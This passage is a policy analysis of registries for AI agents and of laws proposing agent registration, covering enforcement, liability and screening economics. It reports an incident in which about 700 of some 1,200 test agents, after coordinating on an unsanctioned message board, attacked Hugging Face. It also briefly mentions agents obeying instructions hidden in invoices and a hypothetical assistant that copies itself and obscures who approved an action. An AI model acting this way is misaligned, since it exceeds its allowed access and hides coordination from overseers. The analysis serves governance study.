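An agent that lost its registration could try another authority, since the draft lets any organization run one. But the new registration would help only if callers trusted the new authority's private certificates. Courtney and colleagues expect callers to eventually download a list of compliant authorities from a shared registry. Whoever maintained that list could drop a careless authority, as Google drops certificate authorities from Chrome, and could set rules for all authorities more easily than any single authority could.

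For now, GoDaddy runs the registry and the log, and its public certificate authority signs server certificates for registrants who don't bring their own. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that if one organization operates both the authority and the log, anyone who compromises it could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash on a separate public ledger. This would expose any later change to the log's history, but not a registration that was already false when the operator logged it.

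### AGNTCY, Entra and ERC-8004

No central authority can remove an agent from the AGNTCY directory. According to Singh and colleagues, each record's name is a hash of its contents, and the producer signs the record. Anyone relying on a record can therefore check who produced it and whether it has been changed, whichever server it came from. The operator of one server could delete a malicious agent's record, but users could still get an identical, verifiable copy from any other server that holds one. Singh and colleagues present the absence of "centralized choke points" as an advantage. It makes the directory hard to shut down or censor, but it also means there is nobody a regulator could instruct to remove an agent from the whole directory.

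Microsoft's Entra Agent ID has the opposite strengths. A company uses it to manage its agents and set what each may access, so its administrators can cut an agent off from the company's systems. Of the registries discussed here, it probably has the most effective way to remove an agent, but it works only inside the company. If a bakery's agent contacts a mill, the mill can't use the bakery's directory to learn about that agent.

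ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone who pays the network's fee can register an agent. The registrant receives a token that represents the agent and can link to a file describing it. Registrants can list any addresses they like in that file, and nobody verifies them. The owner can also transfer the token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good reputation along with it. Under ANS, by contrast, a change in control of the domain ends the registration.

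*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 networks, along with 527,270 pieces of feedback on agents. The identity count measures only how many records exist. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the three busiest networks, which had about 173,000 registered agents by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file with at least one working address. Together, these were roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total.

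In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) found that only 67 of the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum listed any service, and that ten accounts held 51% of the agents. A contributor to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, objects that Ethereum's high fees push activity to other networks and that many dealings are not recorded on a blockchain. The higher figure for Base supports the first point, but even there 85% of registrations did not lead to a usable agent.

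ERC-8004 also has a system for rating agents, which could in principle supply the record of conduct that ANS lacks. An agent's owner may not rate it, but anyone, including the owner, can open more accounts and rate it from those. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. On Base, 91% of reviewers showed signs of coordinated fake reviewing, and discarding their feedback left 87% of the rated agents there with none. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but this part was not yet in use on the networks they studied.

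### Six registries compared

| Registry and operator | Who can enter | What the operator checks | Who can remove an entry | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, run by community maintainers | Anyone with a domain or GitHub account | Control of the name and of the software package | The maintainers, though marketplaces may keep it | 49,562 entries (October) |
| ClawHub, run by OpenClaw | In early 2026, anyone with a week-old account | Scans for malware since February | OpenClaw | 67,478 skills (May) |
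| Agent Name Service, run by GoDaddy | Anyone with a domain | Control of the domain, and later whether live records match the log | GoDaddy | Unknown |
| AGNTCY directory, spread over many servers | Anyone who can sign a record | The signature and the hash | Each server's operator, for that server's copy | Unknown |
| Entra Agent ID, run by each company on Microsoft's service | The company's own agents | Whatever the company's policies require | The company's administrators | Unknown |
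| ERC-8004, run by programs on blockchains | Anyone who pays the fee | Whether the account may change the entry | No operator | 386,665 identities |

None of the five registries open to outsiders requires a legal identity. A GitHub account, a domain or a blockchain account gives an investigator a starting point, but each can lead to an unverified email address or to nothing. The twelve accounts on ClawHub show how little protection these checks offer against people willing to discard their accounts.

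ClawHub also shows that an operator can add checks quickly when it has a reason to. OpenClaw began scanning skills soon after Koi's published findings embarrassed the marketplace and showed that its users' passwords were at risk. The maintainers of the MCP Registry still leave moderation mainly to others, and their policy doesn't commit them to a response time. An operator that faces no public pressure or legal duty can leave its checks as they are.

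## Which laws and bills require registration?

Listing an agent in the MCP Registry or the Agent Name Service is voluntary. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require agents to register if they use the largest online platforms through an official interface. The EU's AI Act requires registration of some AI systems, but few agents are among them. China plans a registration platform for agents.

### Access in exchange for registration

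Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is mainly a competition measure. A large platform can shut out agents made by other companies or steer shoppers to its own, and the bill would require it to let each user bring an agent of their choice. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) gives the example of an Amazon customer who appoints her own agent to manage purchases. If she uses Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

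In return, the agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and accept certain duties to the user. Only registered agents would have a right to enter, a benefit that most voluntary registries cannot offer.

The discussion below uses the wording of the June draft, Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The introduced bill could differ in details such as the number of days, but its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives the same length, 25 pages, and lists the same statutes. An analysis of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also matches the draft on registration, duties, certification and deregistration.

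### Who would have to register

Suppose the bakery's owner wants an agent to reorder paper bags from an online marketplace with 60 million US customers. The marketplace counts as a "large online platform" because it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year, so it must maintain an interface that agents can use on the same terms as human customers.

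The bill calls the agent a "custodial user agent". Anyone who operates or offers one is its provider and must register before the agent uses the interface. For example, if the owner subscribes to a shopping assistant, the company behind the assistant registers. One registration covers all of a provider's agents, however short-lived.

The definition of a provider also includes a user who runs an agent only for themselves. If the owner installs an open-source assistant on her own laptop and connects it to the marketplace's interface, she has to register with the FTC. She also takes on a provider's duties, most of which she would owe to herself. If a few million people did the same, the FTC would have to evaluate all of their registrations, almost all for harmless agents.

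Under the bill, a custodial user agent is one that a user has expressly authorized in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A bot that logs in with stolen passwords has no such authorization, so on a literal reading its operator has no duty to register, though other laws already forbid what it does. The mill's payment portal is also outside the bill because it has far fewer than 50 million customers.

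Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and click through the site as the user would. Such an agent might never use the interface that triggers registration.

### Self-attestation and the 180 days

The FTC may let providers register by self-attestation, declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or a recognized certification body must then evaluate the registration within 180 days.

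The draft leaves unclear whether the agent may use the platform during those 180 days. It requires registration before access, but the evaluation comes after registration. On a literal reading, a provider could send its agents into the marketplace soon after attesting, and a fraudulent provider might operate for almost six months before anyone evaluated it. If the FTC instead decides that a registration counts only after evaluation, a start-up could wait half a year for its first customer while the platform's own assistant keeps running.

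Senator Mark Warner's office seems to have the stricter reading in mind. Its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) says that limiting access to registered agents guards against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and cites the Facebook quiz app that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used to harvest personal data. Self-declared registration would have done little to stop that app. The summary also describes certification bodies as a way to speed up "pre-vetting".

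The draft also doesn't specify what happens when a registration fails its evaluation. It gives grounds for removing a provider that has broken its duties, but no express power to reject one that looks likely to break them. The FTC could probably fill this gap in its regulations, which are due within a year of enactment. If the FTC missed that deadline, the Act would take effect anyway, and providers would have to register before the FTC had finished the registration rules.

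### Private certification bodies

The FTC may recognize independent organizations to certify agents. Each must publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and reassess certified agents periodically, though the draft doesn't specify how often. Certification is optional, but if a provider has it, its agents are presumed to comply unless someone produces evidence to overturn that presumption.

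A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason to be lenient, as domain registrars do with bulk buyers. The draft therefore bars any body from certifying if a single agent provider or large platform owns or controls it, or provides most of its revenue. The revenue limit applies to each company separately, so a certifier that got 45% of its revenue from each of two platforms would qualify, even though it would depend heavily on both.

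The presumption covers only the duties to users. From a certificate, the marketplace would learn that the bakery's agent probably looks after the bakery, but much less about whether the agent treats sellers honestly.

### What an agent owes its user

The duties resemble those of a lawyer or a trustee. The agent may not:

- benefit itself at the user's expense
- cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm
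- act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations
- use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale
- pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific and revocable permission

It must also protect the user's data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep a real-time record of its actions that the user can ask to see. No contract or consent form can waive any of these duties. A shopping assistant that took a secret commission for choosing one brand of paper bag would break the rule against self-dealing.

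Apart from the general duty of care, these duties do little for anyone but the user. If the bakery's owner told her agent to place 500 false orders, the agent would be following her directions. She could then tell it to delete the record, because the draft exempts records that a user orders the agent to delete. The FTC would regularly assess compliance and take complaints from users and platforms, but it would not receive the records automatically.

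### Striking a provider off

The FTC must write rules for deregistering a provider if it or its agent has broken the duties. The draft is unclear about how much misconduct justifies this. One clause allows deregistration if a provider offers an agent "that has violated the duties", which could mean a single violation. Another attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a "pattern or practice". Since language models make mistakes, the single-violation reading would put nearly every provider at risk of deregistration and give the FTC a great deal of discretion.

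The FTC could also seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. A fault that leaked the data of 10,000 customers would count as 10,000 violations. Fines are probably the bigger threat to a large provider, while a small one could go out of business if it lost access to every major platform at once.

The draft does not set out a hearing or appeal for a provider that the FTC removes from the registry. It leaves the procedure to the FTC, and a provider could presumably challenge its removal in court under general administrative law.

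### When a platform may refuse an agent

The draft allows a platform to refuse or cut off an agent on any of three grounds: its provider has not registered, the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or the customer has withdrawn consent. It does not require platforms to turn away unregistered agents, although Warner's office describes the rule as if only registered agents could get in. A platform that never checked the register would break no clear rule in the draft, although an unregistered provider would.

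A platform must also set its own privacy and security standards for agents, as far as it needs them to address a threat, and file them with the FTC for publication. Suppose the marketplace refuses the bakery's assistant because it stores passwords carelessly. The marketplace has to:

1. report the reason to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details
2. explain to the provider how the agent fell short
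3. allow the provider time to fix the problem, which the draft puts at 14 days, in brackets that mark the figure as provisional

The platform can keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or not supported by the information the platform submitted.

The draft requires notice, a repair period and an appeal only when a platform refuses an agent under its security standards, not when it refuses one for non-registration or repeated fraud. A platform that wanted to keep out a rival's assistant could therefore avoid these protections by accusing it of repeated fraud instead of poor security. The rival could still file a complaint that the platform had broken its duty to offer fair and nondiscriminatory access, but its assistant would be shut out in the meantime and it would be losing customers.

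The platform can also limit traffic and charge for requests above the limit, provided the fees are proportionate to its costs and risks. A provider can ask the FTC to review a fee.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Suppose an owner asks for "enough bags for December" and the agent orders 50,000. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. Existing rules on unauthorized payments and cancelled contracts help only partly. Liability is harder to assign when a seller has planted text on a page to trick the agent into buying, because the owner, the provider and the platform could each plausibly blame another.

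The draft leaves the wider question to a working group of nine federal agencies, which the FTC would have to set up within 180 days. The group would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse or honest mistakes, but the draft sets no deadline for those proposals.

Courts have begun to settle some questions about who is liable for what AI systems do, without any register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In a US case the same year, a court let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues still think courts are too slow to keep up with AI agents. They propose an independent legal registry that ties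 every AI system to an identified person or company, along with machine-readable legal terms that software checks each time an agent acts. Their registry would go much further than Warner's, which covers only consumer agents on big platforms, but a register alone would not settle who is liable for an agent's actions.

### The Hugging Face attack

Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he introduced the bill. OpenAI said the same day that its agents were responsible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation organization METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 carried out the attack.

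The AI AGENT Act would not have put those agents on a register. They were part of an internal test, no consumer had appointed them, and they got in through security flaws rather than an interface for customers' agents. Another of Senator Mark Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office, describes mandatory testing of frontier models before release, led by the National Security Agency, and a public registry of frontier models that have entered commerce. The registry would list models rather than agents. One of the two models behind the attack was an internal prototype, according to Tech Policy Press (2026), so it would probably not have been listed, and testing would have been required only when OpenAI prepared to release it.

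Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over this and other alleged attacks. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California could name a defendant because OpenAI had already come forward.

### Criticism and prospects

Goodman supports the aim of the AI AGENT Act but doubts that anyone can yet verify what it demands. The bill assumes reliable records of what an agent did and why, and a dependable way to withdraw its authority. Records of actions are feasible, but a model's explanations of its own reasoning are not reliable enough to reveal whether it has strayed. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to tell which one caused the harm. An agent also has to infer what its user wants, so if it picks an expensive hotel, a wrong guess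 may look much like a hidden preference for the hotel's owner.

These objections apply more to the duty of loyalty than to registration. The FTC could check who a provider is without knowing how its model reasons. It would have much more trouble proving that an agent had been disloyal, which is the main ground for removal. Goodman also thinks legal requirements can advance the technology if the government has the capacity to support the work. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write standards for checking an agent's identity, registration status and actions.

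Goodman also worries about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman thinks the registration requirement in particular may assume a more independent FTC than now exists. The vague grounds for deregistration make this worse, because an agency under political pressure could find a violation in almost any provider's record.

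Warner introduced the bill alone, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it was pending in July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A related bill, the ACCESS Act, is a discouraging precedent. It would have required large social media platforms to open up to competing services. Warner has promoted it since 2019, but Congress has not adopted it.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

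The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to register themselves and their high-risk AI systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market or into use (Article 49). Article 71 requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the database, most of which the public can read. A provider that fails to register can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

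Whether a system must be registered depends on what it is for. The Act lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and border control. Most agents fall outside the duty because their uses, such as paying invoices or buying paper bags, are not on the list, however independently the agents act. If a software company sold the bakery an agent for ranking job applicants, the company would have to register it. The bakery would not, because the only users of high-risk systems who must register are public bodies and those acting for them.

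A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. The bakery's owner may use it for recruitment even if its maker didn't intend that. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, which include registration. Few small businesses are likely to know this.

The 2024 Act has substantial exemptions. Systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a section of the database that is closed to the public, and those for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is listed, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must register that decision too, so that outsiders can question it.

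The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and dropping registration for systems that providers had judged exempt.

Providers enter their own information, and nobody has to approve an entry before it appears. The database is a public record for regulators and researchers, and no platform has to consult it before dealing with an AI system.

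### China's plan and the crawler bill

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the country's economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents, according to the Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The plans include a registration platform and digital identities for agents, and filing with the authorities in sensitive sectors.

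Commentators disagree about how binding the document is. Its form suggests that it directs officials and does not yet impose duties on developers. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the agencies present it as a way to carry out an earlier policy of the State Council, China's cabinet, on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council's English summary calls the measures "guidelines" and gives as much space to promoting agents as to controlling them. It calls for safety and names 19 uses for agents, from scientific research to public services.

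Chinese regulators normally impose filing duties through separate rules. For instance, their 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require providers whose services can sway public opinion to file details within ten working days of launch. A compulsory agent registry would probably need similar rules. Unlike the FTC, Chinese regulators already have experience running such a filing system.

In the US, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act of July 2026 would make AI web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, disclose their identity and purpose. A website could then decide whether to admit a crawler that gathers training data. Disclosure takes less work than registration because each crawler can announce itself, but a website needs a way to check that the announcement is true. A dishonest company could give another company's name unless the website asked for a signature like those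 Visa gives to shopping agents.

### Comparing the two registration duties

The AI AGENT Act and the EU's AI Act contain the clearest duties to register.

| | AI AGENT Act (US bill) | AI Act (EU law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Whoever offers or operates the agent, even for their own use only | The provider, and public bodies that use the system |
| What triggers it | Use of a large platform's interface for agents | A use on the Act's high-risk list |
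| Who may remove | The FTC can deregister the provider, and a platform can refuse the agent | National authorities can order the system off the market |
| What appeal exists | To the FTC against refusals on security grounds, with none set out for deregistration | Remedies under national law |

The bakery's agent would trigger the American duty by buying bags on a large US marketplace and the European duty by ranking job applicants in the EU. Paying the mill's invoice through the mill's own portal would trigger neither.

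## Which safety obligations could a registry enforce?

A registry operator can enforce an obligation only if it can tell when someone has broken it. Under the AI AGENT Act, the FTC could easily spot a missing registration but would struggle to prove disloyalty. Other obligations fall between these two, depending on what the operator can observe.

### Facts at entry

Suppose a registry of payment agents requires each provider to have a company number, a staffed contact address, liability insurance and a recent security audit. When the provider of the bakery's agent sends in its documents, the registry operator looks up the company, calls the insurer and asks the auditor whether the report is genuine. These checks take much less effort than monitoring an agent at work, and the registry doesn't list a provider that fails one.

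The main problem is that the documents go out of date, since the provider could cancel its insurance the day after admission. The operator can partly solve this by making the registry entry expire when the document does. Courtney and colleagues' sample record for the Agent Name Service (ANS) includes an audit report with its issuer, a hash and an expiry date, so software could reject the report once it expires. The sample also includes a list of the agent's software components, but the provider issued that list itself. ANS requires neither document.

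Entry rules can also make it harder for a removed provider to come back. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft standard, would tie every identity to a physical chip whose key nobody can copy, so each fake identity would require its own device. The attackers on ClawHub published 1,184 malicious skills from twelve accounts, so at $50 a device they would have paid only $600. If the marketplace had also limited each identity to ten skills, they would have needed 119 devices, or about $6,000.

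### Facts visible from outside

Anyone can test some obligations without the provider's help, such as keeping a working address where a principal can revoke an agent's authority. According to Senator Warner's office, the AI AGENT Act would require agents to let users do this and to notify the platform when they do. A registry operator could open a dummy account, give the agent a small budget, revoke its authority and check whether it stops. Software could repeat the test weekly for every entry. Just checking whether servers respond would have shown the MCP Registry's maintainers the dead addresses that researchers found in their list.

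The ANS draft has sensible rules for this kind of monitoring. Monitors must distinguish an agent they cannot reach, which may only have a network fault, from one whose published records have changed. They should detect a changed DNS record within 24 hours. Every finding must include cryptographic proof that the registration authority can check for itself. Because everyone sees the same evidence, enforcement can be largely automatic.

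However, a test shows only how the agent treats the tester. A provider that recognized the dummy account could honour its revocations and ignore those of real customers, so the registry operator would have to use accounts that look ordinary. As with ANS, the operator could confirm the declared version number but not which model was running.

### Conduct in transactions

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 false orders to flour mills. The registry operator does not see the orders, so it has to learn about them from the mills, a card network or the agent's own logs. The ANS standard of proof does not work well here, because a monitor can compare a DNS record with the ANS log, but that log contains nothing that would contradict a false order. A competitor of the agent's provider could also invent complaints.

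A registry operator could enforce limits written into an agent's signed authorization. If the bakery's authorization caps spending at $4,000 and the mill holds a signed payment order for $40,000, the two documents prove the breach to anyone. The operator could enforce an expiry date or a list of permitted sellers the same way. To enforce a rule against deceiving sellers, however, someone has to hear both sides. A court or arbitrator can do that, and the operator can then act on the ruling.

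Even a well-documented complaint comes after the harm has begun. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. ANS allows five minutes for a revocation to spread, and an agent sending ten orders a second would send another 3,000 in that time. For fast agents, a limit that the mill's software checks before accepting each order would therefore prevent more harm than removing the agent from the registry.

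### Properties of the model

Some safety questions concern the AI model inside the agent, such as whether it obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an invoice. Experts have to test for this, and the operator of a registry with a million entries is badly placed to do so. The operator can require a certificate from a testing body and confirm that it is genuine and current, but usually cannot judge the quality of the tests. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) treats registration of frontier models and registration of agents as separate regimes. Test results would fit naturally in the registry of models, and an agent's entry could link to them.

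A registry of agents would be useful after a model failed a test, because many agents run on the same few models. The registry's operator could find every entry that names the faulty model, warn those who rely on these agents, and suspend any agent whose provider had not updated it by a deadline. Carmakers use vehicle registers in a similar way to reach the owners of cars they recall. The operator would miss any agent whose provider had lied about its model.

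### Two wrong removals in three

Since some harmful services will pass the entry checks, an operator would probably also screen the services it has admitted. Suppose a registry has 1,000,000 services, 5,000 (0.5%) of them harmful, and a screen catches 95% of the harmful services and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful services flagged: 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750
- Innocent services flagged: 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950

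If the operator removes all 14,700 flagged services, 68% of the removals are mistakes. This is because, as on ClawHub, innocent services outnumber harmful ones, here by 199 to 1, so even an accurate screen flags many innocent ones.

Suppose staff review every flagged service before the operator removes it. They confirm 90% of the harmful ones and mistakenly confirm 5% of the innocent ones.

| | Remove everything flagged | Remove after review |
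|---|---|---|
| Harmful services removed | 4,750 | 4,275 |
| Innocent services removed | 9,950 | 498 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 68% | 10% |
| Harmful services left in the registry | 250 | 725 |

At half an hour each, the reviews would take 7,350 hours, a year's work for more than four people. The operator would also have to repeat the screening, because services change. Monthly screening would need about fifty reviewers, and if its errors were independent from month to month, about 11% of innocent services (1 − 0.99¹²) would be flagged at least once a year. Reviewers who saw only the screen's evidence would probably repeat some of its mistakes, so they should also hear from the provider.

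Graded penalties reduce the harm from the remaining errors. If the operator immediately removed every flagged service, innocent services would lose 9,950 × 365, or about 3.6 million, days of business over a year. If it instead suspended each flagged service for three days during review and removed only those that reviewers confirmed as harmful, innocent services would lose about 210,000 days, or 6% as much. Harmful services would still be offline during the review.

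A registry can also match the penalty to the obligation. A provider whose insurance has lapsed could get a warning and a week to renew, while a service that steals passwords should be suspended at once.

The operator can also reduce the share of removals that are wrong by screening groups where harmful accounts are more common. If it applied the same screen to 10,000 new accounts that publish in bulk, and 20% of them were harmful, it would catch 1,900 harmful accounts and wrongly flag 80 others. Even if it removed every flagged account without a review, only 4% of the removals would be wrong. However, honest newcomers would face more scrutiny than established firms.

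### What would make an operator act

If the registry charged $20 a year per entry, and so earned $20 million a year, one round of reviews at $50 an hour would cost $367,500, and removing 4,773 services would lose about $95,000 in fees. The total is about 2% of income. The operator could afford this, but a competing registry that skipped the reviews and removals would save the money and could take on the removed customers. A registry that charges nothing, such as the MCP Registry, has no fee income to pay reviewers.

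A contract with a higher body could require a registry to enforce safety obligations. Courtney and colleagues envisage a standards body that would govern many registration authorities and could drop those that ignored harmful agents. ICANN's record with registrars suggests that the threat of being dropped works only if it is credible.

A law could impose fines, but fining an operator only for the harmful services it leaves in the registry could encourage it to remove innocent ones. Suppose a regulator charges the operator $1,000 for each harmful service left in the registry and nothing for wrongful removals. Removing everything flagged would cost the operator $250,000 in fines and $294,000 in lost fees, or $544,000. Reviewing first would cost about $1.19 million, mainly because the reviewers would mistakenly clear 475 harmful services. A profit-seeking operator would skip the review and remove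 9,950 innocent services, much as banks dropped whole classes of customers. The law would also have to penalize wrongful removals, or at least give providers a right of appeal.

Making the registry operator liable for all harm by registered agents would have the same effect. It would be better to make the operator liable only for failing to do checks it promised, such as confirming a provider's insurance before admitting it, because the operator controls those checks.

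The strongest threat to an operator is probably losing its relying parties, judging by the certificate authorities that lost their market when Chrome dropped them. But the threat works only if a relying party is as powerful as Google and records let outsiders see the operator's mistakes.

Blycha and colleagues want the registry's operator to be independent of every company that runs or deploys AI agents, so that governments need not rely on a vendor's claims about its own agents. The operator would owe duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator. A government could run the registry itself or accredit a private one. Even an independent operator would have an incentive to admit everyone if it earned a fee for each entry. Charging relying parties for lookups instead would remove that incentive but discourage them from checking.

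### A company for each agent

Legal scholars have proposed giving a registry entry more legal weight. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved a proposed connection.

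Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), which identified humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) compares the proposal to the invention of the corporation, which gave sprawling enterprises a registered name and assets that a court could reach.

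To act for the A-corp, an agent would have to present a digital certificate. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners and public keys, so the mill's software could check the certificate in a fraction of a second. The owners' identities would normally be hidden from the mill, but not from investigators.

The registry could also publish what each agent may do. For example, an agent might have permission to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A seller that checked the registry would then reject an order for $12,000. This is one of the most promising enforcement methods available to a registry, because it blocks the order before any money moves and the registry's operator does not have to watch transactions.

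Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to adopt the system voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials. Some agents will present false credentials, and some buyers prefer anonymity. Businesses may also avoid checking because they cannot be blamed for what they did not know. The law would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

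The A-corp has a second, more speculative purpose. It would own the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals, so a fine would make those goals harder to reach. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make agents obey the law even if they do not value obedience. That could work for an agent that plans far ahead and has a lot to lose. It would be much less effective against an agent that could achieve its goal with a single harmful act, since a court cannot take more than the A-corp owns.

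*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration and relies on incentives to register. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records details such as the agent's function, deployer and degree of autonomy, and grants legal protections, including limited liability. Full registration adds a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and a procedure for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

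Limited liability would attract honest companies to the registry, but fraudsters would have little reason to join because they already avoid liability by hiding. Limited liability would also reduce what victims could recover, and the bond would make up for this only if it were large enough. A $50,000 bond would cover one bakery's $4,000 loss, but if the agent caused the same loss at 10,000 bakeries, the bond would cover about 0.1% of the $40 million total.

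Blycha and colleagues object that an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems does not bind what a system does while it is running. They also note that Werbach's remedies apply only after an agent has departed from its registered function. In their own design, software on both sides would check each act against legal terms and could block the act or refer it to a human.

They are right that an entry alone prevents little, but it can still help to trace harm. They compare agent registration to car registration, which does not prevent accidents but identifies someone who can answer for them. An A-corp's published spending limits also partly answer the objection, provided that counterparties check them. Blycha and colleagues' proposed design would cover more kinds of conduct, but both sides would have to install compatible software. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a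 threat model and empirical validation among their open questions.

Ordinary software may already enforce some safety obligations. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the usual division between client programs and servers addresses several concerns about agents, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. The mill's server, for instance, can refuse any payment that does not match an open invoice. This protects the mill, but not a bakery whose agent pays a fraudster, because the fraudster controls the server.

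### Suing the deployer

A simpler alternative is to hold the company that deploys the agent directly liable. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says existing law already allows this. He told a Reuters event in September 2026 that an agent is like any other tool, and that whoever tells it to act is responsible for the result (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He opposed new laws for now and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over recent security incidents.

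Direct liability is enough when the deployer is known, solvent and within reach of a court, and when money can repair the harm. For example, if an accounting company's agent pays a bakery's flour supplier twice from the bakery's account, the bakery knows whom to sue and has a contract and a bank statement as evidence, so a registry would add little.

Liability is less clear when the company only made the tool. In 2024 the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson dissented, and the agency later set the order aside. According to Holland & Knight (2026), one reason was that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use the tool to break the law. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a general payment agent might not be liable if a customer uses it to send false invoices. A registry could help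 by forwarding verified complaints to the company. After receiving fifty, the company would find it much harder to claim that it had no reason to know its agent would be misused again.

A company could also reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Blycha and colleagues report Kolt's point that, under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt would assign liability to whoever could best have prevented the harm and can afford to pay for it. A registry could counter the same incentive by admitting only agents with a spending limit and a working way to stop them.

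Some laws also require a state of mind that is hard to establish when an agent acts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The main one applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer, and a company may not have intended its agent to break in. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar difficulty in tort law, because an agent can cause harm that no individual programmed or anticipated. Registration would identify the company but not prove its intent, so legislators would have to change the legal standard.

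Suing is also hard when the defendant is abroad. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would make developers and deployers liable for harm to businesses and consumers, would also require foreign providers of AI systems to register. The register would make it easier to find whom to sue.

Lawsuits and FTC enforcement usually come after the harm. FTC Chairman Ferguson has said that the agency will "address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). In April 2026 he also told senators that the FTC should not become an all-purpose AI regulator (Hughes 2026, *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

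Waiting is reasonable when the likely loss is a $4,000 payment, but not when an agent could cause more damage than its deployer could pay for. For such agents, the registry operator could require insurance in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do. A provider that wanted a $10 million spending limit would have to find an insurer willing to cover it or accept a lower limit.

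## Could agents and services avoid the registry?

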